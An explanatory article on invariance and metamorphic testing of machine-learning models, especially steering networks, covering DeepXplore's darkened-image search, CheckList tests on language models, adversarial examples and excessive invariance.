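# Invariance testing for machine-learning models and the driving failures it has exposed

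## What an invariance test checks and why it needs no new labels

Invariance testing is a way to find faults in trained machine-learning models. A tester changes an input in a way that should not change the correct answer, runs the model again, and treats a different answer as a suspected fault. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a steering network that turned left on one image of a road but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Both images show the same road, so the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the correct steering angle for either image.

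### What a test score leaves out

A trained model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an output $f(x)$. In the simplest kind of driving network, the input is one frame from a forward-facing camera and the output is a steering angle. The network learns to connect the two from a large set of examples, rather than following a rule written by a programmer. Each example has a known answer, called its label, and a training program adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until the outputs are close to the labels. For a steering network, the label is the angle at which a human driver held the wheel when the camera took the frame.

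Developers set some labelled examples aside before training and score the model on them afterwards. The score on this held-out set (accuracy for a classifier, average error in degrees for a steering network) is a fair estimate of performance on more data of the same kind. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) point out in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* that this assumes the training and test sets are both representative samples of the problem. Randomly splitting one collection of drives cannot check that assumption, because if the camera car never went out in fog, neither set contains fog.

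A condition that appears only rarely in the test set hardly changes average accuracy. Suppose a low sun shines straight into the lens in 10 of 10,000 held-out frames. A classifier that gets all ten wrong loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Pei and colleagues cite a Tesla on Autopilot that hit a trailer that was white against a bright sky, and write that Tesla's test set included no such case. They give no source for the claim about the test set, though a random split would leave this kind of gap.

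More labelled data from rare conditions would help, but it is slow to collect. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe manual labelling as expensive, time-consuming and prone to error. Steering data doesn't need manual labelling because the car logs the wheel angle, but somebody still has to drive in the fog to collect it. The darkened copy in the opening case has no label of its own because nobody drove in those conditions.

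### The test oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Software testers faced this difficulty long before they tested neural networks. A test oracle is whatever lets a tester decide whether an output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling the correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour, and they note that without an automated oracle a human has to judge. According to Liu, Kuo and colleagues, in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, the problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one takes too many resources. *A Formal and Quantifiable Log Analysis Framework for Test Driving* gives the example of a program that computes a sine to 1,000 decimal places, for which a tester has no answer at hand to check against. In 1982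 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote of "non-testable programs", including those that people write because they do not have the answer.

Checking a steering network's output in fog takes a lot of work, because an experienced driver would have to look at each frame and supply an angle. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still lists this difficulty, known as the oracle problem, as a major bottleneck in validating driving systems.

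Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way round it. They assumed that a program that passes its tests still has errors, and they used each passed test, which testers usually set aside as uninformative, to build the next one. Even when nobody can check an output on its own, testers may know how the outputs for two or more related inputs must relate to each other. This required relation is called a metamorphic relation, and metamorphic testing means looking for outputs that break it.

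The sine program shows how this works. For every $x$,

$$\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x.$$

A tester can check a program that computes sines without knowing the correct value of $\sin 1.234$. The numbers $1.234$ and $\pi - 1.234$ have the same sine, so if the program's results for them differ by more than rounding error, it has a fault. The expected relation between the results need not be equality. Suppose a search for rooms in Sydney on a booking site returns 1,671 results. The tester can't tell whether that list is complete, but adding a price filter should return a subset of it, so any result that appears only after filtering reveals a fault in the search.

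One of Chen and colleagues' examples is closer to what testers later did with driving networks. A program solves a system of linear equations by Gaussian elimination. The order of the equations does not affect the solution, so the tester swaps two of them and solves again. The sample program had a small error in the code that chooses the pivot, the entry it divides by at each step. On a system of three equations it returned $(0, 0, \tfrac{1}{3})$, which is correct, so no check of that output, such as substituting it back into the equations, could have revealed the bug. After the second and third equations were swapped, the program reported that there was no solution.

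Swapping equations is an invariance because it changes the input but not the right answer. In other metamorphic relations, the right answer changes in a definite way. For example, mirroring a road image should reverse the steering angle.

### The procedure, step by step

In *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Non-Testable Programs*, Murphy and Kaiser write the transformation as a function $t$. This gives a compact description of the test for an invariance, as follows.

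1. Choose a seed input $x$, for instance a frame from a recorded drive, and run the model to get $f(x)$.
2. Apply a transformation $t$ that should leave the right answer unchanged, such as a small reduction in brightness. The result $t(x)$ is the follow-up input.
3. Run the same model on the follow-up input to get $f(t(x))$.
4. Compare the two outputs. If they differ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, fixed in advance, the pair is a violation.

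Software engineers usually refer to source and follow-up test cases. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines the relation over a sequence of inputs and outputs, so a test can involve more than two runs. The driving studies mostly need only pairs.

The inference from a violation to an error is short. Write $y$ for the right steering angle, which by assumption is the same for $x$ and for $t(x)$. The gap between the two outputs can be no larger than their two errors added together:

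$$|f(x) - f(t(x))| \;\le\; |f(x) - y| + |f(t(x)) - y|.$$

If the left side exceeds $\varepsilon$, then at least one of the errors on the right exceeds $\varepsilon/2$. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, a violation means the network was more than 5 degrees off on at least one of the two images. The test needs no new labels because the calculation never uses the value of $y$. It does need the invariance, which a person states once and a computer can then apply to thousands of frames.

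A violation does not show which of the two outputs is wrong. If the seed came from a recorded drive, its old label, the human driver's angle, can help. When $f(x)$ is close to that angle and $f(t(x))$ is not, the follow-up output is probably the wrong one.

An invariance test can also miss serious errors. A network that returns a steering angle of zero degrees for every image passes every such test, but it cannot steer around a bend. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* addresses the same weakness by pairing edits that should leave the answer unchanged with edits that normally change it. The first kind alone cannot catch a model that ignores a changed condition and repeats a memorised result. A low number of violations is therefore weak evidence of good driving, while a violation is fairly strong evidence of an error somewhere, provided that the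 invariance holds.

### How the method reached machine learning

Ten years after the first report, Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues set out to classify the relations that learning programs should satisfy. Their paper was *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008). Hasan's *Automatic Detection of Metamorphic Properties of Software* (2009) reproduces their list of six kinds of change to the data: permuting its order, reversing its order, adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, removing some data and adding some.

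Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, turned this into eleven specific relations and tried them on two classifiers in Weka, a widely used open-source package. One of the two was k-nearest neighbours. It stores its training samples as rows of $m$ attributes, finds the $k$ rows closest to a new case, and returns the commonest label among them. Their relation MR-1.2 runs: permute the $m$ attributes in all the training samples and in the test case, and the predicted label should remain unchanged. The reason lies in the distance formula. For a stored sample $s$ and a new case $a$ the distance is

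$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j}(s_j - a_j)^2},$$

and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

Xie and colleagues then planted faults in the code to see which ones the relations would detect. One fault replaced "add this squared difference to the total" with "set the total to this squared difference", so that only the last attribute counted towards the distance. On simulated data with well-separated classes, the faulty program's error rate in cross-validation, a repeated form of held-out scoring, was 1.55%, against 0.06% for the correct program. Few people would suspect a bug from that score. Reordering the attributes puts a different one last, which changes the neighbours and sometimes the answer. The program violated MR-1.2 on 7.67% of the input pairs and also violated five other relations. Of 24 faulty versions of the k-nearest-neighbours program, 19 violated at least one relation,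 and three of the other five behaved just like the correct program under the inputs and settings used.

In the same study, Xie and colleagues separated necessary properties, whose violation proves a fault in the code, from properties that a user would merely expect, whose violation calls for a closer look. For example, a user would expect renaming the classes to change only the names in the output. But correct code can violate this when two labels tie for first place, because the program has to pick one and the renaming can change its pick.

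This matters more for driving than it did for Weka. Xie and colleagues tested the program that does the learning, and they could derive MR-1.2 from a formula. No formula gives the right answer for a finished steering network, so the relation rests on the claim that slightly dimmer light does not move the lane. A violation also need not mean that the code has a bug. The training program may have run as its developers intended and still have produced a function that responds to brightness when it should respond to the shape of the road. Finished models can also violate relations while scoring well. *From Principles to Practice* describes a satellite-imagery model with strong overall accuracy that violated one relation, which tied its output to a vegetation index, on 47.2% of 5,000 input pairs.

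*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) traces the next step, to driving networks, through DeepTest and its successor, DeepRoad. In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues changed the lighting and weather in road images. Pei and colleagues detected errors by differential testing, in which they gave the same image to several networks and took disagreement as the sign of an error, although the pair of images they printed can naturally be read as showing a broken invariance.

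### From a violation to a failure on the road

For that pair, the network processed two still images and returned two steering decisions. No car crashed, although the caption describes the car as crashing into the guardrail. Concluding from such a result that the model would fail on the road requires four premises.

1. **The right answer is unchanged.** A driver should steer the same way in both images. For a slightly darker road this is hard to doubt. For heavy fog it is less clear, since a careful driver might slow down and take the bend differently.
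2. **The changed input could occur.** Some real camera on some real road would deliver an image like the follow-up input. Lowering every pixel value by the same amount is easy to program, but dusk does not work that way.
3. **The output change is large enough to matter.** A swing from left to right on a bend plainly is. A shift of half a degree may be smaller than the difference between two competent drivers.
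4. **The wrong output leads to wrong driving.** A camera delivers many frames each second, so one bad angle may vanish among good ones, and other parts of the car may override it. It may also push the car off its line, so that the next frame is harder than the last.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. The tester can argue from the driving task alone that the answer should not change, but has to compare the follow-up image with what cameras record and justify the tolerance in terms of lane position or safety. The tester also has to let the model drive, in simulation or on a track, to learn what a wrong steering angle does to the car.

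The claim about the road requires all four premises, but what a violation means depends on which one fails. If the right answer did change, the violation may be a false alarm. If no camera could produce the image, the network did make a mistake, but on an image it will never receive. If the shift is too small to matter, the tolerance was too tight. If the rest of the car corrects for the wrong angle, the network still has a real fault that could cause a crash after the next change to the software around it.

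## Deciding which transformations should leave the answer unchanged

Treating a violation as an error assumes that the right answer is the same for both images. A tester has to justify that assumption from knowledge of the task. The model's outputs are not enough, because they may differ either when the model makes a mistake or when the right answer changes.

### Invariance, equivariance and one-sided relations

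Write $f$ for the model, as before, and $f^*$ for the function that returns the correct answer. Nobody can write down $f^*$ for steering, but people know some facts about it. An invariance is a fact of this form:

$$f^*(t(x)) = f^*(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } t \in T.$$

The set $S$ contains the seed inputs that the claim covers, such as daytime frames from roads with lane markings. The set $T$ contains the transformations within their stated range, such as every brightness cut of up to 20%. The model $f$ does not appear in the formula, so an invariance can hold for a task even if every existing model violates it. *Current Symmetry Group Equivariant Convolution Frameworks for Representation Learning* (2024) likewise defines a symmetry as a transformation that leaves the label function unchanged, and that function is part of the task.

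Driving often allows more than one correct answer. Suppose any steering angle within a band of width $w$ is acceptable for a frame $x$. Invariance then means that the transformed frame $t(x)$ has the same band. A model's steering angle can move from one edge of the band to the other without being wrong, so only a change larger than $w$ proves an error. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested steering networks on synthetic snow and rain and accepted small differences in angle because these may still be safe.

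Zhang and colleagues also give a general form that covers more than invariances. In the notation used here it is

$$f^*(t(x)) = u(f^*(x)),$$

where $u$ describes what the transformation does to the correct answer. Adding $2\pi$ to an angle leaves its sine unchanged, so $u$ does nothing and the relation is an invariance. Reversing the sign of the angle reverses the sign of the sine. In that case $u$ is a change of sign, and the relation is an equivariance.

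For many facts about driving, people know only the direction of the change. Fog should not raise the correct speed, but no formula gives the exact reduction. If $v^*$ is the correct speed, the tester can state only that

$$v^*(t(x)) \le v^*(x).$$

A one-sided relation can also apply to sets. For example, stray laser points far from the road may add to the set of detected obstacles but must not remove any from it.

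One-sided relations also reveal errors without new labels. If the model's speed rises when the tester adds fog, at least one of the two speeds is wrong. A model that does not slow down at all still passes this test. Requiring a lower speed would catch that model, but it would raise a false alarm wherever the original speed was already low enough for fog.

### Invariance and directional tests for language models

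These ideas also apply beyond images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. It includes invariance tests and directional expectation tests, in which the output should change in a known way. It also includes minimum functionality tests, which are small sets of simple examples with known answers.

One of the tasks Ribeiro and colleagues tested was sentiment analysis, in which a model classifies a text as positive, negative or neutral. They took unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines and replaced one place name with another, for example Cuba with Canada in a tweet asking an airline to fly there. The change should not affect the sentiment. Google's commercial service failed on 20.8% of the tweets and Amazon's on 14.8%. The researchers counted a failure only if the predicted class changed and its probability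 moved by more than 0.1, which excluded borderline tweets whose class changed because of a tiny shift in probability.

One directional test added a negative sentence, such as "You are lame.", to the end of a tweet. Nobody can say how far the sentiment score should fall, but it should not become more positive. Google's score rose by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

Another task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. Replacing a person's name in both questions should leave the answer unchanged, but replacing it in only one should make the pair non-duplicates, because one question would then be about Donald Trump, for example, and the other about John Green. Ribeiro and colleagues tried both edits on BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used research models that scored about 91% on the standard test set. Their failure rates were 11.8% and 9.4% when the name changed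 in both questions, and 35.1% and 30.1% when it changed in one. A model that ignored names would always pass the first test but do badly on the second.

*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies CheckList's types of test to in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

### Each invariance has a task and a range

A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a small rotation, but after half a turn it is a 9. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) therefore limits the rotation to a moderate range, for instance 30 degrees either way. The paper bases this limit on how people write, since the angle of a digit varies with the writer's handedness and how the paper lies on the desk. The range can also depend on the class. An upside-down 4 is odd but still a 4, so an experiment in *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) allowed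 any rotation for most digits but only 45 degrees either way for 6s and 9s.

Changing the question can remove an invariance. Rotating a photograph of a face does not change whose face it is. But *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) includes an experiment on rotated photographs of faces in which the label is the angle of rotation, so even a small turn changes the right answer.

The set $S$ matters as much as the range. It is safe to assume that a 5-degree turn preserves the label only for digits that start out roughly upright. If it did so for every image, 36 such turns would also preserve the label, and a 6 would have the same label as a 9. A tester who uses follow-up images as new seeds can therefore end up with images outside $S$ without noticing.

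The mathematical theory of symmetry avoids this problem by working with groups. In a group, every transformation has an inverse that undoes it (*Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization*, 2020), and applying two transformations in turn gives another one in the group. Most transformations in driving tests do not form a group, because no transformation can restore the detail that fog hides, and two permitted reductions in brightness can together exceed the permitted limit.

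Mirroring a road image reverses the correct steering angle if the task is to follow the current lane and the camera sits on the car's centre line. But on a two-way road where traffic keeps right, the mirrored image shows the car in the left-hand lane. If the task includes driving on the correct side, the car may need to move back across the road. Mirroring also makes signs read backwards and reverses the direction of a roundabout. Reversing the steering angle is safer for images from the middle lane of a one-way road, where the two sides look alike and neither is meant for oncoming traffic.

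Fog does not change the shape of a road, so a driver should turn the wheel about as far in fog as in clear air. The driver should also slow down, because less of the road is visible. Adding fog therefore gives an invariance for steering and a one-sided relation for speed. The steering invariance is only approximate, since the wheel angle that holds a car on a bend depends somewhat on its speed. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* uses a similar speed relation, which requires the car to slow down when day changes to night.

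A steering angle should be expected to stay the same only under transformations that leave the road visible. In *DeepTest* (2017), Tian and colleagues start from a broader relation, that the angle should not change significantly under any lighting or weather, which cannot be literally true. If a frame of a left-hand bend and a frame of a right-hand bend are both darkened until every pixel is black, they become identical, so no function can return the correct angle for both. The same argument applies to any other transformation strong enough to hide the road. One way to find the limit is to measure when people can no longer see what they need to steer.

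### Where the relations come from

Some relations come from physics and geometry, and testing them requires transforming everything that affects the answer. Lindvall, Porter and colleagues (2017), in *Metamorphic Model-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems*, ran the control software of autonomous drones in a simulator. They rotated and shifted whole flying scenes and required consistent behaviour, because neither change should affect how a drone flies. One fault they found was in the algorithm for sensing and avoiding obstacles, which failed on certain numerical values and made the drone crash.

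After hundreds of tests with different rotations, the team found that the drone had trouble landing in some of them. They had rotated all the objects but not the sun, so in some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad. Because the scenes were not true rotations of one another, the difference in behaviour did not violate the relation the testers had in mind. It still exposed a real weakness, since a drone should be able to land on a shaded pad. The team solved the problem with a vision sensor that was less sensitive to changes in lighting.

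If a symmetry is incomplete, the tester can weaken the relation. In *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, a simulated drone flew from one point to another past obstacles, then back. An obstacle can have a different shape when approached from the other side, so the relation required at least one avoiding manoeuvre each way, rather than the same number. On flights without obstacles, the testers required the two durations to match within 3 seconds. They widened this to 10 seconds after a gap of about 7 seconds, which they attributed to an overloaded computer. The alarms stopped, but the wider tolerance would also hide a real delay of the same length.

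Testers can also find these transformations in a system's specifications. If an obstacle detector is documented as discarding laser points outside the drivable area, a tester can add points there and check that its output stays the same. For a whole car, testers can use traffic law. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMT*, used language models to turn 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules into relations of the form "given this road, when this changes, then the car should do that". Three experts in metamorphic testing judged whether the relations matched the rules, and over 93% of their ratings for each region were positive.

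The objections show that the other relations may leave out conditions on the car's initial speed. The system derived from a German rule on speed limits that adding a 50 km/h sign should make the car slow down. One expert objected that a car already driving below 50 has no reason to. The system also turned a Californian rule about green lights into a relation that the car should keep its current speed, which is wrong for a car waiting at the light. Liang and colleagues handle both cases by restricting $S$ to seeds in which the car is driving faster than the posted limit or, for the green light, is already moving.

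They also asked 15 licensed drivers whether a driving model's predicted motion was reasonable in 118 pairs of original and altered scenes. The drivers' judgement matched the test result in 66.2% of cases. In 14.8%, the model violated the relation but the drivers saw nothing wrong. These cases made up about a third of all violations. In one of them, the testers added snow and the model kept its speed, which the drivers thought safe enough. In the remaining 19%, the drivers objected to behaviour that satisfied the relation, such as slowing for a red light without stopping. Agreement among the drivers was only fair, so their judgement is not a firm standard either. Still, the result suggests that testers should not treat every violation of a rule-based relation as dangerous driving.

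People who know a system well can supply relations that an outsider would miss. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service, which already had extensive tests. The team came up with roughly 30 new tests, about half of them invariance or directional tests, and found many previously unknown bugs. But experts can also state a relation too broadly. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing* includes the relation that a car avoiding an obstacle should keep the same steering when the obstacle becomes larger or smaller. This is reasonable for a small change in size if the car's path already leaves enough room, but a much wider obstacle needs a wider path.

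A program can also learn the range of an invariance from data. Augerino, the method introduced in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, adjusts how far it transforms images during training and stops when further transformation harms its predictions. In the rotated-digit experiment in *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, Augerino learned a single range of about 119 degrees either way for all classes, far beyond the 45 degrees that the data allowed for a 6. A learned range can serve as a suggestion, but a person still has to check it against the task.

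The last limit is the operational design domain, the conditions of road, weather, light and speed in which a driving system is designed to work. If the domain excludes fog with less than 100 metres of visibility, a steering error when visibility is 40 metres does not violate the requirement to drive in fog. The correct behaviour may be to stop or to hand control to a person, and testing for that requires a different relation.

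### Adversarial examples and corruption benchmarks

Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has designed to make a model fail. In the most common kind, an attacker searches for a small change to the pixels that alters the model's answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it by two conditions on a correctly classified input $x$ and its altered version $x'$:

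$$f(x') \ne f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change to the input, whereas in an invariance test it was the tolerance on the output. The definition assumes that no change within this limit alters the correct answer, so an adversarial example of this kind violates an invariance. The two methods differ in how they choose the follow-up input. An attacker usually adjusts the pixels until the model fails, which may produce a pattern that no camera would record. In a basic invariance test, the tester chooses a change for its meaning in the world, such as less light, and applies it to many seeds without first searching for failures. The test therefore measures how often the model fails for the chosen seeds and changes, whereas the attacker's search shows only that a failure exists.

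The size of a pixel change also does not reliably indicate whether the correct answer has changed. Tramèr and colleagues made two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch, one with the bird replaced by a pineapple and the other with random noise spread over the image. Both were equally far from the original by a standard measure of distance, but a classifier should change its answer only for the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building a distance measure that always agrees with the correct labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. For a driving test, it makes more sense to state the range in terms of the scene, for example as metres of visibility.

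A corruption benchmark is closer to an invariance test. It measures a model's accuracy on labelled images altered by a fixed list of changes, such as noise, blur and fog. Its score depends on the labels, whereas an invariance test compares the same model's outputs before and after a change. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times loses marks on the benchmark but passes the invariance test.

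Accuracy can also change little when many answers change. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 clear images and on 75 of their foggy versions. Fog may have turned 15 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy then falls by only 5 points, although at least 25 of the 100 answers changed.

### Excessive invariance

A model can also fail through excessive invariance, which means keeping its answer when a change to the input has changed the correct answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call such a change semantic, and they call a change that leaves the correct answer the same a nuisance. Ordinary invariance tests apply nuisance changes to detect models that react too much.

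In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 10 in a 100-dimensional space, and the network reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then found directions in which they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. The network had reached perfect accuracy without using all the information that separates the spheres.

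They obtained a similar result with photographs. They built a network that could run backwards to reconstruct an image from its internal values, only some of which determine the predicted class. The researchers combined the values that determine the class from one image with the remaining values from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. An attack on an ordinary network, which cannot run backwards, showed the same failure.

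Jacobsen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label. Once a few features are enough to predict it, training does not push the network to use the rest.

Training a model to be stable can make this worse. Tramèr and colleagues studied the problem on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Some MNIST models are mathematically guaranteed not to change their answer under small changes to the pixels. One had a proven accuracy of at least 87% when every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used an algorithm to alter 100 digits within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and asked people to label the results. The model kept the original label for 96 of the 100 images but matched the people's labels on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers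 had altered by hand, it matched the people's labels on 12%. The proof about $f$ was correct, but it relied on a false assumption about $f^*$, that a change of this size could not turn one digit into another.

Other models built to be robust to small changes showed the same weakness. Among the images whose digit people agreed had changed at this limit, an ordinary model matched the human labels on 51%, while five robust models matched them on between 8% and 27%. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits, changes that leave the answer the same, improved agreement with people but did not remove the problem. These results come from small images of digits and do not measure how often a driving model would fail in this way, but they show why a low violation rate needs a second kind of test, in which the output has to change.

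### A set of relations for a lane-keeping model

Suppose a team is testing a model that takes one camera frame and returns a steering angle and a target speed. The model's operational design domain covers marked roads in a country where traffic keeps right, by day and night, and in fog with at least 100 metres of visibility. The relations below are examples the team could write down before running the model. The numbers are also only examples, and a real team would have to justify its own. "Unchanged" means that any change in the outputs is within the tolerance.

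| Transformation | Range | Output concerned | Expected relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the light level | A driver can still see both lane markings | Steering angle | Unchanged |
| Lower the light level | A driver can still see both lane markings | Target speed | Unchanged or lower |
| Add fog | At least 100 m of visibility remains | Steering angle | Unchanged |
| Add fog | At least 100 m of visibility remains | Target speed | Unchanged or lower |
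| Repaint a car parked off the road | Any ordinary car colour | Both | Unchanged |
| Mirror the image | Middle lane of a one-way road, centred camera, no signs or other traffic | Steering angle | Same size, opposite direction |
| Move the viewpoint to the right within the lane | 0.3 to 0.5 m, same heading | Steering angle | Further to the left |
| Replace a straight road with a left-hand bend | Bend clearly visible and close enough to need steering | Steering angle | Clearly to the left |
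| Add a pedestrian in the lane | 15 to 40 m ahead, car moving at 50 km/h | Target speed | Lower |

The last three rows are the partner tests. A model that returned the same steering angle and speed for every frame would fail all three, but it would pass all the light, fog and paint tests, and also the mirror test if its fixed angle were zero.

In the viewpoint row, the expected output depends on the size of the shift. Tian and colleagues count small geometric changes to the image, which can include a slight sideways shift, among those that should leave the steering angle almost unchanged. A larger shift looks like a car that has drifted within its lane, so the model should steer back. For shifts in between, the team cannot say with confidence whether the output should change, and it should leave them out of both tests.

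The team can also combine the rows. It adds fog to a frame, makes a copy with the viewpoint moved 0.4 metres to the right, and compares the two steering angles. The angle for the shifted copy should still be further to the left. This catches a model that returns the same moderate angle for every foggy image. On gentle bends, such a model could pass the fog test because its fixed angle stays within the tolerance of the clear-weather angle.

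## Darkened images: the tests by Pei and colleagues

Pei and colleagues used a search program they built, DeepXplore, to find the darkened road image that made a steering network turn right instead of left. The program takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image until they disagree about it. The researchers ran it on fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying photographs, detecting malware in PDF files, detecting it in Android apps, and steering a car.

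### Three steering networks and their 99.9% accuracy

All three driving networks are variants of DAVE-2, a design by the chip company Nvidia that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. Pei and colleagues used 101,396 frames of driving data from the online school Udacity for training and 5,614 for testing. DAVE-orig copies Nvidia's design. DAVE-norminit leaves out the first normalisation layer, which rescales the values passing through it, and begins training from normalised random weights. DAVE-dropout has fewer layers and uses dropout, a training method that switches off random units so the network does not depend too heavily on any one.

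| Network | Neurons | Reported accuracy | Typical error, if angles are in radians |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig | 1,560 | 99.91% | 1.7° |
| DAVE-norminit | 1,560 | 99.94% | 1.4° |
| DAVE-dropout | 844 | 99.96% | 1.1° |

The accuracy figures are not the share of frames that a network got right. A steering angle can take any value, so Pei and colleagues report 1 minus the mean squared error:

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2,$$

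where $y_i$ is the human driver's angle for frame $x_i$. This number depends on the unit of measurement. The paper does not name the unit, but radians give plausible errors. For DAVE-orig, the mean squared error is 0.0009, and its square root is 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees. The same errors measured in degrees would give a mean squared error of about 3 and an "accuracy" of about −195%.

The measure also gives high scores to networks that cannot steer. If the human driver's angles have a root mean square of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, a network that always returned zero would score 96%. A typical error of one or two degrees is respectable for ordinary frames, but "99.9%" makes the network sound far more reliable than that.

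### The search for disagreement

Pei and colleagues describe the algorithm for classifiers. Write $F_k(x)[c]$ for the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$.

1. Take an unlabelled seed image $x$ that all the networks put in the same class $c$.
2. Pick one of the networks, $j$, at random.
3. Compute the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the objective

$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

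4. Adjust the gradient so that the change stays within a chosen constraint, multiply it by a step size $s$, and add the result to the image.
5. Run all the networks on the new image. If network $j$ disagrees with the others, save the image and move to the next seed. Otherwise return to step 3.

For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the objective would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. DeepXplore uses the gradient to adjust the image while holding the networks' weights fixed. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the weights instead. The tester needs access to the inside of every network to compute the gradient.

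The first part of the objective rises as the other networks become more confident in $c$, and the second part rises as network $j$ becomes less confident. The weight $\lambda_1$ balances the two. In the last term, $f_n(x)$ is the output of a unit that no test input has yet activated. Pei and colleagues include this term to raise neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

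A DAVE-2 network returns a single angle and no class probabilities, and the paper does not give a separate objective for that case. The obvious substitute is the angle itself, so the search would push one network's angle to the right and the other two to the left, or the reverse.

### One step under the lighting constraint

Without a constraint, the search could change each pixel separately. The lighting constraint makes it change every pixel by the same amount. The image becomes brighter if the average of the gradient is positive and darker if it is negative. Two other constraints cover part of the image, either with one rectangle to imitate a blocked lens or with many tiny black rectangles to imitate a dirty one. Pei and colleagues used those two only for examples printed in their paper, so their counts for the driving networks come only from changes in brightness.

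An invented example with four pixels shows how one step works. The pixel values are 120, 80, 200 and 15, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. Three networks choose between left and right, and all choose left, with probabilities 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The algorithm picks the third network. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and the coverage term left out, the objective is

$$0.70 + 0.65 - 0.60 = 0.75.$$

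Suppose the gradient is $(0.003, -0.005, -0.004, 0.002)$. An unconstrained search would brighten the first and last pixels and darken the other two. The lighting constraint uses only the average, which is −0.001, so every pixel gets darker. With a step size of 10, the value used in the driving experiments, the new pixels are 110, 70, 190 and 5. The gradient entries add up to −0.004, so the objective should rise by about $10 \times 0.004 = 0.04$, to 0.79.

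The new probabilities for "left" might be 0.69, 0.64 and 0.54. All three networks still choose left, so the program takes another step. If that step lowers the third network's probability to 0.48, that network chooses right, and the program saves the image. Most of the image's pixels are 20 levels darker than in the seed. The fourth pixel stopped at 0, which is black, because pixel values cannot go lower.

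It may seem odd that such a plain change can alter a steering decision at all. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values, $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Adding $\delta$ to every pixel changes that sum by

$$\delta \sum_i w_i.$$

If the weights add up to zero, as they do in a unit that only compares the two sides of an edge, the brightness change has no effect. But ordinary training does not force the weights to add up to zero, and when they don't, the change passes into the later layers, which are not guaranteed to cancel it out.

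### What the search found

Pei and colleagues drew 2,000 random seeds from the test set for each run. They report 1,720 difference-inducing inputs for DAVE-orig, 1,866 for DAVE-norminit and 1,930 for DAVE-dropout, which is 86%, 93% and 97% of the number of seeds. Finding the first one took about half a second on a laptop. The method does not always find this many, since one of the digit networks yielded only 827 with the same settings.

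DAVE-dropout has the best reported accuracy and also the highest count. The high count does not mean that it drives worst in dim light, because the networks' outputs differed on each counted input, and the network that differed from the others may have been correct.

The best-known result is the guardrail pair, where the paper identifies the left turn on the seed image as correct. The fault is clear without comparing the output to a second network's, and this is the only kind of evidence in the study that a reader can check by eye. For the thousands of other inputs, what the count means depends on two settings that the paper does not specify.

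### How different and how dark

Two classifiers disagree when they name different classes, but two steering networks almost never return exactly the same angle, so a tester has to decide how large a gap counts as a disagreement. Pei and colleagues give no threshold in the paper, but the arrows on their printed driving images show which way the car would turn, which suggests that they compared directions.

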